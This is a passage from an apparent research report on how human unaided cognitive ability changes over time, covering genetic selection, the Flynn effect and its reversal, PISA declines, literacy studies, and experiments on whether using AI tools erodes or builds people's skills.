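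These studies use the ordinary scores, which include the environmental effects that Tan and colleagues measured. On The Infinitesimal, Gusev argues that these effects could explain the whole trend. Less educated families have tended to have more children for social reasons, and a score that partly reflects social background would make this pattern look like natural selection. He reads the family-based results of Tan and colleagues as showing roughly no genetic link between schooling and number of children, but a positive one between cognitive performance and number of children, which would mean that selection is slowly raising ability. Gusev stresses that the uncertainty is large. But if even the direction of the change is in doubt, forecasts should not include a precise rate of genetic decline.

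None of these studies shows that technology is the cause either. Contraception is a plausible cause, because it lets people choose when to have children, and much of the effect depends on that timing. But longer schooling and women's paid work would have much the same effect, and none of the studies separates the three.

### How far genes could move during a forecast

Animal breeders have a simple formula for predicting how much a trait will change from one generation to the next:

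R = h²S

*S* is the parents' average for the trait, counting each parent once per child, minus the population's average. *h*² is heritability, the share of the variation in the trait that comes from genetic differences passed from parent to child. *R* is the resulting change in the trait's average in the next generation.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the heritability of IQ is 0.5 and that parents average 0.5 points below the population mean. Then

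R = 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25 points per generation.

The children would average 99.75 instead of 100 if their upbringing was no better or worse than their parents'. They would inherit only half of their parents' shortfall because the other half came from the parents' environment. If we replace 0.5 with the 19 per cent that Tan and colleagues attributed to common variants, the change would be about −0.1 points. That is probably an underestimate, since rare variants matter as well.

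The fertility gap behind these figures is modest. People above the average IQ have a mean of about 112, and people below it have a mean of about 88. If the upper half had 1.92 children each and the lower half had 2.08, the parents' average IQ, weighted by number of children, would be 99.5, which is the half-point shortfall in the example.

Over 40 years, or about one and a half generations, newborns' average would fall by less than 0.4 points, and the average for working adults would fall by even less. But test scores rose by about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, which is too fast for genes to explain.

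Kong and colleagues' higher estimate of 0.3 points per decade would lower newborns' average IQ by 1.2 points in 40 years. This is the largest figure in any of these studies, and it relies on the ordinary scores that Gusev criticises. It is still less than a tenth of a standard deviation, so natural selection gives no reason to doubt the weak form of the independence assumption for inherited capacity.

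Changing that conclusion would take a much larger fertility gap. To lower the average by five points in 40 years, with a heritability of 0.5, parents would have to average about seven points below the population mean in each generation. For that to happen, people in the lower half would need to have nearly four times as many children as people in the upper half.

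## Whether modern life has changed unaided reasoning

People take intelligence tests without books, calculators or phones, so the scores measure unaided ability. Average scores rose by about three points a decade during the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. Since the 1990s the rise has slowed in many countries and reversed in some. Unaided test performance has therefore changed, but it is harder to say whether people reason better than their great-grandparents did, and how much technology had to do with it.

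### A century of rising scores

Publishers reset the average score to 100 whenever they update an IQ test, which hides any change in performance. To detect a change, researchers have to give old and new versions to the same people, or the same version to successive generations. In *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, Pietschnig and Voracek (2015) combined 271 samples of this kind, covering almost four million people in 31 countries from 1909 to 2013. They found gains that differed by type of ability.

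| Type of ability | Typical task | Gain in IQ points per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid | Finding the rule in a pattern or number series | 4.1 |
| Spatial | Turning an object in the mind | 3.0 |
| Full-scale | A mixture of tasks | 2.8 |
| Crystallised | Vocabulary and general knowledge | 2.1 |

Full-scale IQ scores rose by almost 30 points between 1909 and 2013, but this must exaggerate the change in what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. The average person of 1909 would score about 70 by 2013 standards, which is around the usual threshold for an intellectual disability, and nobody believes that half the population of 1909 was intellectually disabled.

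The rise was also uneven. Fluid scores rose by 0.93 points a year between 1924 and 1935, by only 0.20 between 1938 and 1952, and by 0.43 between 1952 and 1985. After that the rate halved. Crystallised scores hardly changed after 1987.

### What brothers in Norway reveal

Norway has used the same test for military conscripts since 1954, so its records are unusually good for tracking one population over time. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, examined the scores of men born between 1962 and 1991. According to the magazine Reason, the average rose from 99.5 for men born in 1962 to 102.3 for those born in 1975, then fell to 99.4 for those born in 1989. Scores rose and fell at about the same rate, a little over two points a decade.

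Some researchers had blamed such declines on genes. They argued that less able parents have more children, and that better schools and health care hid the effect until those improvements ran out. Bratsberg and Rogeberg tested this by comparing brothers. Full brothers each inherit a random half of each parent's genes, so younger brothers are, on average, no worse off genetically than older ones, even if less able couples have more children and the national average falls. A genetic decline would therefore appear in comparisons between families but not between brothers. The same is true of a decline caused by immigration, or by anything else that differs between families but is the same for all the sons in one.

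A change in schools or in how children spend their time would affect brothers differently, because the younger one encounters it at an earlier age. Based on the Norwegian trend, a boy born five years after his brother should score about one point higher if both were born before 1975, and about one point lower if both were born after. Researchers have to allow for younger brothers' tendency to score slightly below older ones. Bratsberg and Rogeberg found both the rise and the fall among brothers.

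How well the two trends match depends on the method. *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2019), a short account for general readers, reports that a simpler comparison gave a much smaller decline among brothers than among families. The trends coincided fully only in a second analysis, which allowed for changes in the effect of birth order, for missing scores, and for the fact that the brothers of very high scorers usually score closer to the average. Missing scores mattered because more men had no score towards the end of the period, and these men tended to have low-scoring brothers, so the recorded average was too high. These corrections are sensible, and even the simpler comparison showed scores rising and then falling within families.

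The method can't exclude every genetic explanation. Fathers pass on more new mutations as they age, for example, so younger brothers carry slightly more of them. But that would push scores down in every decade, so it could not produce a rise followed by a fall. Bratsberg and Rogeberg also found no sign that less able Norwegians had more children, and among men, the more able had more. They conclude that the causes were environmental, but their data do not show which part of the environment was responsible.

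### Conflicting results from the United States

Dworak, Revelle and Condon (2023), in *Looking for Flynn effects in a recent online U.S. adult sample*, analysed the answers of 394,378 American adults who took a free online test between 2006 and 2018. Scores fell on pattern problems and on letter and number series, changed little on verbal reasoning, and rose on rotating three-dimensional shapes. The overall score fell by the equivalent of about two IQ points a decade, or about three and a half among people of the same age and education. Scores fell fastest among 18- to 22-year-olds and people without a four-year degree.

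The people in this study chose to take the test, which came with feedback on their personalities, and the kind of person who does that may have changed. Between 2011 and 2018, the scores of 18-year-olds on a longer version fell by nearly one point a year. A change in which 18-year-olds found the website is a more plausible explanation than young Americans losing more than six points in seven years. Comparing people with the same education can also mislead. If the strongest of those who would once have stopped at high school now go to college, but score lower than the students already there, the average falls in both groups even though nobody's ability has changed.

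Dworak herself warned against concluding that Americans are becoming less intelligent. In Northwestern University's *Americans' IQ scores are lower in some areas, higher in one* (2023), she suggested that people may just be getting worse at taking tests, or tests of this kind. Using other American data, Flynn and Shayer (2017) found in *IQ decline and Piaget* that scores in the United States kept rising at their historic rate of 0.3 points a year through 2014. They also found losses in the Nordic countries and gains in South Korea at twice the American rate. South Korea industrialised late, so its gains fit the idea that modernisation raises scores for only a few generations.

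The German evidence for a decline is stronger than the American evidence because the samples represent the whole school population. Oberleiter, Patzl and Fries compared 19,474 secondary-school pupils and found that reasoning with figures fell by about five IQ points between 2012 and 2022.

### Whether the tests measure the same thing

Test scores can change between generations without any change in the ability behind them. A vocabulary test from 1954 gets harder as its words go out of use, and a pattern puzzle gets easier once children have seen similar puzzles in magazines. Psychologists say a test has measurement invariance if people with the same ability can expect the same score whatever their generation.

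They check this with a model of how each part of the test relates to the ability:

score on part *j* = τ*ⱼ* + λ*ⱼ* × ability + chance

Here λ*ⱼ* is how strongly part *j* depends on the underlying ability, and τ*ⱼ* is the score someone of average ability would get on it. If the test is invariant, both numbers are the same in both generations, so a rise in ability must raise the parts in proportion to their λ. If λ is 0.8 for a word test and 0.4 for a pattern test, a rise of half a standard deviation in ability should raise the word score by 0.4 and the pattern score by 0.2. But if the word score rises by 0.1 and the pattern score by 0.6, no single change in ability can account for both, and something specific to the patterns must have changed.

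Jelte Wicherts and colleagues (2004) applied this check to five datasets from the Netherlands, Denmark and Estonia, in which two generations had taken the same tests. Measurement invariance failed in all five. Scores on the parts of each test had not risen in the pattern that growth in the underlying abilities would predict, so such growth could not fully explain the Flynn effect.

More recent work supports this. Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025), in *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, found that the rise in Norwegian scores up to 1993 came mainly from the pattern problems, and the later fall mainly from the word and number problems. They attribute neither to a change in general ability. The environment therefore did cause the differences between the brothers Bratsberg and Rogeberg studied, but apparently in particular skills. *To g or Not to g?*, a study of American children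 tested between 1957 and 1999, also found that the gains on different parts of the test were not proportional to how well those parts measure general ability.

Abilities can change even when a test fails the check for invariance. Norwegian conscripts got better at patterns and then worse at arithmetic without a calculator, and both are unaided abilities. The German pupils' decline in figure reasoning remained after the check, so it is unlikely to be an artefact of the questions. *Inconsistent Flynn effect patterns may be due to a decreasing positive manifold* (2024) suggests a possible reason why skills now move in different directions. People who do well on one kind of mental test usually do well on others, but this link has weakened, perhaps because people specialise more. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* describes the same weakening in Austria between 2005 and 2018, while scores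 there were still rising.

### Reading and arithmetic in the OECD's surveys

School tests measure skills closer to what employers want than pattern puzzles do. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs PISA, a test of 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. More than 760,000 students took part in 2025. According to the OECD, average scores in its member countries fell between 2015 and 2025 by 28 points in reading and 22 in mathematics, but only modestly in science. A year of schooling at that age corresponds to about 20 points. The standard deviation is about 100 points for PISA and 15 for IQ, so the fall in reading is equivalent to roughly four IQ points in ten years.

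The details suggest that students find it harder to concentrate, or are less willing to. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* reports that success rates fell most on questions about long texts, and more in the later parts of the test than at the start. The share of students who rushed through simple sentences and got them wrong rose from almost 7 per cent in 2018 to 11 per cent in 2025. Students also said they had put less effort into the test. PISA results have no consequences for the students who take it, so reduced effort may explain part of the decline. The OECD's checks make it unlikely that the decline is an artefact of measurement, but it is hard to tell from a test whether students can't read a long text carefully or don't try to.

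Phones are the most obvious technological explanation for the decline. More students now spend over an hour a day on social networks or video games, and reading for pleasure was already declining before 2018. The OECD doesn't go as far as saying that these habits caused the fall in scores. It also considers classroom disruption, absence from school and the pandemic, although the length of school closures predicts the results poorly. Sweden kept its schools open in the spring of 2020 and its reading score fell by 21 points between 2022 and 2025, while Costa Rica closed its schools for about 20 weeks and had no significant change. AI chatbots can't have started the decline, because reading scores peaked in 2012, ten years before ChatGPT came out.

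Adults have fared somewhat differently. The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills tests people aged 16 to 65, and its latest results, published in December 2024, compare 2023 with about a decade earlier. Average literacy improved significantly only in Denmark and Finland, and it stagnated or fell elsewhere. Numeracy improved in eight countries. Finland's adults improved in literacy even though its 15-year-olds' reading scores have fallen since 2015 at a rate of 55 points a decade, one of the largest falls anywhere.

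### Schooling, health and technology as causes

Of the explanations that compete with technology, schooling has the best evidence. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) combined 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people and estimated that an extra year of education raises IQ by one to five points, depending on the method. The estimate was about one point when researchers compared people who had scored the same as children, about two when they used changes in the law on school attendance, and about five when they compared children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school. Changes in the law are the most informative for long-term trends, because they affect whole populations and the scores usually come from adults. Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine in the 1960s, one municipality after another. Christian Brinch and Taryn Galloway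 (2012) used the staggered timing to estimate a gain of 3.7 points per added year among men tested at about 19.

If average schooling in a country rose by six years over the century, two points per year of schooling would account for 12 of the 30 points gained. This is a rough estimate, since the sixth extra year may do less than the first. Pietschnig and Voracek have little doubt that education contributed, but note that the largest gains were in fluid reasoning, which schools hardly teach, and that scores rose even among children too young for school.

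Nutrition and health could explain gains at those ages. People grew taller during the twentieth century, which suggests that they were better fed as children, and gains in height slowed late in the century, much as gains in scores did. Overall IQ gains dropped from 0.72 points a year between the world wars to 0.21 during the Second World War. Hunger and stress may explain the drop, though Pietschnig and Voracek did not test this. Lead harms children's developing brains, and by one estimate, restrictions on lead in petrol and paint have added four to five IQ points in the United States since the 1970s. Leaded petrol is a clear example of a technology changing unaided ability, but it did so by poisoning people, not by changing how they used their minds.

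Smaller families are a weaker explanation for the rise in IQ scores. Parents with fewer children can give each more attention, but Pietschnig and Voracek found that since 1960 scores have risen faster in countries with higher birth rates. Willingness to guess on multiple-choice tests accounts for some of the gains, though it can't explain gains from before such tests were common.

The timing of the gains does not fit the argument that screens, diagrams and machines raised scores by giving people constant practice with abstract images. Fluid scores rose fastest between 1924 and 1935, when few homes had many images to look at, and scores in rural Kenya rose by about 1.8 points a year between 1984 and 1998 without much modern technology. Pietschnig and Voracek also cite a study in which expert video-game players did no better on pattern problems than non-players. Practice with abstract images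 would help most with the tests that rose fastest, and the American improvement in rotating shapes fits the argument, but one skill out of four is weak support.

Technology may better explain some of the recent losses. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* describes work by Storsve and colleagues, who attribute the fall in Norwegian conscripts' arithmetic and vocabulary scores partly to reliance on digital tools for calculation and partly to outdated words in the test. Men born after 1975 grew up with cheap calculators, and cognitive offloading would weaken their arithmetic. But nobody has compared conscripts who used calculators a lot with otherwise similar conscripts who did not.

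Pietschnig and Voracek conclude that people in safer and richer societies grow up more slowly and have children later, which leaves more time and energy for developing mental skills. They add a "social multiplier", by which small gains spread because people make one another's surroundings more demanding. This explanation is plausible, but it describes modern life as a whole more than any single cause, and technology is involved in all of it.

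### Learning to read

Comparing test scores across generations can't isolate the effect of one technology. Literacy is easier to study because some adults never learned to read, often because there was no school near them or their families needed them to work. Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues (2010) scanned the brains of 63 adults in Brazil and Portugal. Ten could not read, 22 had learned as adults and 31 had learned as children. In readers, an area on the underside of the left side of the brain responded to written words, and it responded more strongly in better readers. Written sentences also activated the network that handles speech, and a region involved in hearing responded more strongly to spoken language. Most of these differences also appeared in people who had learned to read as adults.

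Dehaene and colleagues also found that the area that responded to words responded slightly less to faces in readers than in non-readers, possibly because words and faces compete for space there. Alexis Hervais-Adelman and colleagues (2019) looked for this effect in a larger study of adults in northern India and did not find it. In their study, reading was associated with stronger responses to other images too.

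People who never learned to read also tend to be poorer than readers, so comparing the two groups can't prove that reading caused the differences. A better test is to teach people to read, as Michael Skeide and colleagues (2017) did with Hindi-speaking adults in rural India. After six months of lessons, activity in the visual areas of the learners' brains was more closely coordinated with activity in deeper regions that help direct attention and eye movements. Those who progressed most in reading showed the largest changes. The study was small, but it shows that learning to use an old technology can change adult brains within months.

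Learning to read also changes what people can do with spoken language. In 1979 José Morais and colleagues asked Portuguese adults to add or remove a sound at the beginning of a word. When the result was a nonsense word, people who had never learned to read mostly failed, while people from similar backgrounds who had learned as adults mostly succeeded. Evidently, speakers don't need to notice individual sounds until they learn to read an alphabet.

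It is unclear whether literacy changes reasoning in general. In the early 1930s the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria told villagers in Central Asia that all bears in the far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there are. Some who could not read would not answer because they had never been there. Those with a little schooling easily concluded that the bears were white. Flynn later used such interviews to explain the effect named after him. He thought modern people had become used to reasoning about hypothetical cases and abstract categories, which IQ tests reward, but that their ancestors were just as capable in everyday matters. However, the villagers who could read had learned at school, so either literacy or schooling could explain why they answered differently.

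Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole (1981) studied literacy separately from schooling among the Vai of Liberia. The Vai have their own script, invented in the nineteenth century, in which each character stands for a syllable. People learned it from friends or relatives, outside school, and used it for letters and accounts. Other Vai learned to read Arabic by studying the Qur'an, or English at government schools, and many could not read. Scribner and Cole gave all these groups puzzles in logic, memory and sorting.

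People who could read only the Vai script did no better than non-readers on most of the general reasoning tasks. They did better on tasks that resembled their use of the script, such as breaking speech into syllables or giving clear instructions to someone who was not present. Students of the Qur'an were better at memorising a growing list in order, which is how they learned the text. English schooling had the broadest effect, most consistently on how well people could explain their answers.

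The Vai used their script for a narrow range of purposes and had few books written in it. Literacy might do more for reasoning in a society full of newspapers, contracts and textbooks, where reading gives access to other people's arguments. Scribner and Cole's results are still strong evidence that learning to read is not enough to make people reason more abstractly.

### How large, general and lasting the changes are

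Environmental change has changed unaided test scores much more than natural selection could. At the twentieth-century rate, average scores would rise by 12 points in 40 years, and at the rate of the recent Norwegian decline they would fall by more than eight. The largest estimated effect of selection over the same period was 1.2 points. A 40-year forecast that compares machines with unaided people therefore can't treat human ability as constant.

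These changes are less general than one would infer from a single IQ figure. Pattern-solving improved far more than vocabulary, and arithmetic declined in Norway while spatial rotation improved in the United States. A forecaster would need the trend for the particular skill a benchmark tests, since the trend in average IQ may not apply to it. Literacy, the clearest case of a technology changing the unaided mind, affects reading and speech perception far more reliably than it affects logic.

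Some of the changes are easy to reverse. Norwegian scores rose by almost three points over 13 years of births, then lost that gain over 14. Adults can also gain or lose skills after school. The OECD compared people who were 15 in 2009 with adults born in the same years and tested later. In the Nordic countries, literacy was higher at about 30 than at 15. In Hungary and South Korea, it was higher in early adulthood but had returned to about the age-15 level by 30. The OECD tested different people at each age, using different tests, so these comparisons are only a rough guide to how individuals change. The ability to read is more durable, because daily life gives fluent readers constant practice.

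A decline that begins among the young would barely lower the workforce's average score at first. Suppose each year's new 18-year-olds score 0.2 points lower than the last, roughly the Norwegian rate, and older people's scores stay the same. After ten years, the new entrants would make up about a fifth of people aged 18 to 65 and score one point lower on average. The average for the whole group would have fallen by only 0.2 points.

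## What using AI does to the skills people keep

Unlike trends in test scores, controlled trials can isolate the effect of AI. But they provide evidence about unaided ability, and about whether skills fade without practice, only if researchers test people after taking the AI away.

Assisted performance is how well someone does with AI, and retained performance is how well they do once it is taken away. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) sets out how to measure the difference. Suppose pupils practise with a chatbot for a month and then score 85 per cent with it and 55 per cent without it, while similar pupils who practised alone score 65 per cent. The 30-point drop, which Trattner calls the tool-removal cost, mainly measures how useful the chatbot is. The 10-point gap between 55 and 65 measures its effect on the pupils' skill. The chatbot users may still have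 improved. If everyone started at 50 per cent, they gained 5 points, compared with the 15 they would have gained by practising alone.

Trattner also recommends waiting before the final test, using problems people have not seen before, and adding a group that does not practice. Hardly any researchers studying AI have done all of this. Most test people within minutes of removing the AI, and only a few look at skills people had already mastered.

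### Tests on the same day

The best-known trial took place in a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned about 50 classes, with nearly a thousand pupils, to one of three ways to practise mathematics. Some classes had only their notes and textbook. Others also had a plain chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and looked like ChatGPT. The rest had a GPT-4 tutor designed to give hints without revealing answers. In each of four 90-minute sessions, the teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then everyone took a closed-book exam on similar problems.

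Pupils with the plain chatbot scored 48 per cent higher in practice than the textbook group, and pupils with the tutor scored 127 per cent higher. On the exam, the plain-chatbot group scored 17 per cent lower than the textbook group (0.27 against 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a fifth of a standard deviation), and the tutor group scored about the same as the textbook group. Assisted performance was therefore a poor guide to what pupils had learned.

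The plain chatbot answered the practice problems correctly only 51 per cent of the time when Bastani and colleagues tested it, but pupils' exam scores did not fall noticeably more on the kinds of problem where its reasoning was often wrong. The researchers concluded that pupils did worse mainly because they had used the chatbot as a "crutch". Pupils with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they had.

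Adults learning a new skill had a similar problem. In a 2026 study for the AI developer Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library they didn't know, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz straight afterwards, the AI users averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The AI users finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The sample was small, and nobody tested the programmers again later.

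In these trials, people learned less than they could have. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, came closer to testing whether people also lose skills they already have. They asked 354 American adults to solve 15 fraction problems online. About half had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems and then lost it without warning. This group got 57 per cent of the last three problems right and skipped 20 per cent, compared with 74 per cent and 11 per cent for people who never had the AI.

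Some of that gap came from how the researchers excluded participants. They left out anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and the AI helped weak participants pass that threshold, so the exclusions removed 43 people from the unaided group and only six from the AI group. Liu and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 667 people, basing exclusions on a short unaided test at the start. The gap shrank to 71 per cent against 77, and the difference in skipping was no longer clear.

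People don't forget how to subtract fractions in fifteen minutes, so even the smaller gap probably reflects effort more than ability. Participants earned the same whether or not their answers were right, and someone who has just had instant answers may see little point in working out the last three problems. Reduced effort could still weaken skills over time if people who give up sooner also practise less, but the experiments were too short to show this.

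Other same-day tests have found no harm. Trattner describes an experiment by Karny and colleagues in which AI improved people's results on a decision-making task while they had it and made no detectable difference afterwards. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which less educated adults who had used AI did modestly better on a follow-up task without it. The gain among more educated adults was too small to rule out chance.

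An AI system designed for teaching can do much better. Kestin and colleagues (2025) taught two physics topics to 194 Harvard students. Each student learned one topic in a class built around group problem-solving and the other at home with an AI tutor that the researchers had designed to go one step at a time. Students learned about twice as much with the tutor, typically in less time. They were able and motivated, so the result may not apply to all students. They also took the test straight after each lesson, so the trial didn't measure how much they remembered later.

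### Tests a week or more later

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) tested whether the effect of AI on learning lasted a week. The study gave 211 American undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. A random half could use any AI tool, and about 70 per cent of them did. On a test without AI straight afterwards, the group with access to AI scored 7.2 points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, or 0.21 standard deviations, and they wrote somewhat better essays without AI.

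The one-week result is less certain than the first, because a gap that large would arise by chance about seven times in a hundred even if AI made no difference. Students with AI broke the rules more often on the first test, but nobody broke them on the second. Students who had not used AI were far too optimistic about it, guessing that it would have raised their scores by 25.5 points.

André Barcaui (2025) found the opposite after a longer gap. He gave undergraduates a surprise test 45 days after they had studied a topic. Those who had studied with ChatGPT averaged 57.5 per cent, and those who had studied without it averaged 68.5 per cent. Trattner describes a study of repeated use by Rani and colleagues, in which people discussed questionable claims with an AI system over four weeks. They judged claims better with its help, but their judgments of new claims straight after using it got worse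 from week to week. The study had no comparison group without AI, so boredom or harder claims could also explain the decline.

Martín De Simone and colleagues at the World Bank (2025) tested a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria in which secondary pupils practised English with Microsoft's Copilot, guided by a teacher. Pupils randomly assigned to the programme later scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the others on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, and 0.23 higher on the English part. The other pupils had no extra lessons, so some of the gain may come from the additional hours and the teachers.

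Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other studies of AI and learning and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations. That average is probably too high. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, which pools 1,840 results from 67 earlier meta-analyses, reports strong evidence of severe publication bias, meaning that studies with favourable results are more likely to be published. It also reports extreme differences between studies, and when studies differ that much, an average tells us little about any one use of AI. NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, reports that a journal has retracted a meta-analysis, based on 51 studies, that credited ChatGPT with improving students' learning.

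### Hints, answers and study time

These trials seem to conflict mostly because people had the AI do different things. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments in which researchers randomly varied how learners used the same AI tool, and compared the learners' later scores without it.

| What the researchers added to the AI tool | Later unaided score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Instructions to the AI to give hints and withhold answers | 0.18 higher |
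| A set sequence of prompts for learners to follow | 0.78 higher |
| A requirement to take notes | 0.13 to 0.14 higher |
| Written advice on how to use the AI | 0.22 higher |
| Written advice, in a different experiment | No gain |
| A tutor that guided learners through the steps | No clear gain |

These gains are relative to people using the ordinary tool, not people without AI. The hint-giving version in the first row is the tutor from the Turkish school, and its users did only as well as the textbook group. It also had the teachers' solutions and a list of common mistakes, so hints were not the only difference between it and the plain chatbot.

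The usual explanation is that people remember what they have worked to recall or figure out for themselves. Someone who asks for a hint still has to do part of that work. Contractor and Reyes add that using AI also weakens the incentive to learn. A student who writes an essay alone has a reason to understand the subject beyond the learning itself, because understanding it makes the essay better. When an AI writes the essay, the student's effort no longer improves it, and that extra reason disappears.

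The same pattern appears when people choose how to use AI. In the second fractions experiment, the 61 per cent of AI users who mainly asked for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems alone. Those who mainly asked for hints solved 76 per cent, almost the same as people who never had AI. In the undergraduate trial, students who had AI do the work for them handed in far better essays than anyone else, but a week later their unaided essays were no better than those of students without AI. Only about seven students used AI this way. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked an AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who did not ask.

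These comparisons are weaker evidence than the results in the table, because people chose whether to ask for answers, and those who asked may have been less interested or less able to begin with. Liu and colleagues found that their groups had scored about the same on the unaided test at the start, but that test had only three easy problems, which can't show much about motivation. Microsoft sells AI to schools, and its 2025 review, *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom*, also concludes that general-purpose chatbots without such safeguards can harm critical thinking.

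Contractor and Reyes gave students with and without AI the same 35 minutes, and both groups used nearly all of it. The students with AI spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. Outside an experiment, people often use AI to finish sooner, and a student who does 20 minutes of homework instead of an hour will probably learn less overall, even if they learn more per minute.

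### Years of ordinary use in schools

Researchers can't easily keep a random half of pupils away from AI for years, so the longest studies compare people who took it up at different times. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) uses 30 months of records on 26,811 secondary pupils in one county in central China, about 80 per cent of whom had started using AI by June 2025. For each pupil who started, the economists compared the change in results afterwards with the change over the same months among pupils who never started.

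Within about six months of starting to use AI, pupils' homework scores rose by 18 per cent and the time they spent on each assignment fell from 64 minutes to about 45, but their scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20 per cent. Pupils who had started at least two years earlier scored 24 per cent lower than expected on the senior high school entrance exam and 18 per cent lower on the university entrance exam. The losses were concentrated among the roughly four-fifths of established users who finished their homework faster than almost anyone without AI. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users did about as well as them in exams.

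Monthly exam scores fell by 1.4 standard deviations, which Gabriel Demombynes, in the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, calls extraordinarily large by the standards of education research. The figure is so large partly because it uses average scores across seven to nine subjects. These vary less between pupils than scores in one subject, so the same loss is about twice as large when measured in standard deviations. In mathematics alone, the fall was 0.84 standard deviations, which is still very large.

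Demombynes also suggests that some pupils may have turned to AI because of a shock that would have lowered their marks anyway, such as parents leaving to find work elsewhere. Strömberg and colleagues reply that only five pupils without AI ever saw their marks fall that much over six months. They add that the marks of future users and non-users had followed almost the same path until the users started.

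There are two other reasons to doubt the size of the loss. The economists estimate that AI cut pupils' total study time by only 5 to 6 per cent, though homework may teach more per hour than lessons do, and pupils may also have relied on AI in class. The pupils also had to recall, up to three years later, when they had started using AI, and one group gave October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out. A loss is believable and agrees with the Turkish trial, but the county's figures probably overstate how much AI alone caused.

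American data point the same way. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, analysed ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics program whose publisher employs several of them. Students can easily paste a word problem into a chatbot, but a problem that involves drawing on an interactive graph is harder to hand over. The researchers used this difference to separate the effect of AI from other trends, and found that AI had reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and how much they learned from them.

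The losses among Chinese pupils may not be permanent. Pupils who had used AI for five months were about 25 per cent behind in early 2023 but only 16 per cent behind by June 2025. Strömberg and colleagues think pupils or teachers may be adapting.

### People who already have the skill

For most forecasts, experienced workers matter more than pupils, but the evidence about them is thinner. The most widely reported case comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres before and after the software arrived, counting only procedures done without it. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients in the three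 months after. If the software caused that drop, doctors working without it would miss adenomas in about 60 more patients per thousand than before it arrived.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists this as the only direct evidence of lost skill that its search found, and notes that the seasons or a different mix of patients could also explain the change. The study's other figures give more reason for caution. With the software switched on, the same centres found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, also below the doctors' earlier unaided rate. Something that made detection harder both with and without the software would explain this, and the centres were busier in the second period, with nearly 1,400 colonoscopies. It is also unclear how much the software helps. According to *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among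 endoscopists*, randomised trials suggested that it raises detection, but studies in ordinary practice have since questioned this.

Other workers have kept some of what they gained. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) studied customer-support agents whose software suggested replies, and found that agents who had used it for some time still resolved problems faster when outages made the suggestions unavailable. Contractor and Reyes cite a trial by David Autor and colleagues (2026) in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Perhaps senior lawyers knew enough to see why the assistant's draft was better than their own.

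The longest record of retained performance comes from the board game Go. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman program to grade 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. The quality of play changed little for decades, then rose markedly after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and these new moves were better than earlier ones. Professionals train with programs but compete without them, so the improvement is in unaided ability.

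Some of the improvement among Go players who train with AI programs may be memorisation. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues found that the gains were largest early in the game, where players can copy sequences they have studied. Professional Go is also unusually well suited to learning from AI, because a player gains nothing by letting a program play a practice game and has good reason to work out why its move was better. In most jobs, people are rewarded for the finished work, so they are tempted to hand the task over.

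### General reasoning

No study yet shows that using AI has a lasting effect on general reasoning, for better or worse. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) came to the same conclusion after reviewing the evidence for decline in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, and called irreversible decline an open question. School exams, fraction problems and colonoscopies all test particular skills.

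In the study most often cited as evidence of general decline, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 adults as they wrote short essays in three sessions over four months. Some used ChatGPT, some a search engine, and some no tools. The ChatGPT users showed weaker coordination between brain regions and were much worse at quoting from the essays they had just handed in. But those sessions measured people while they were using AI, and people find it hard to quote a text they haven't written.

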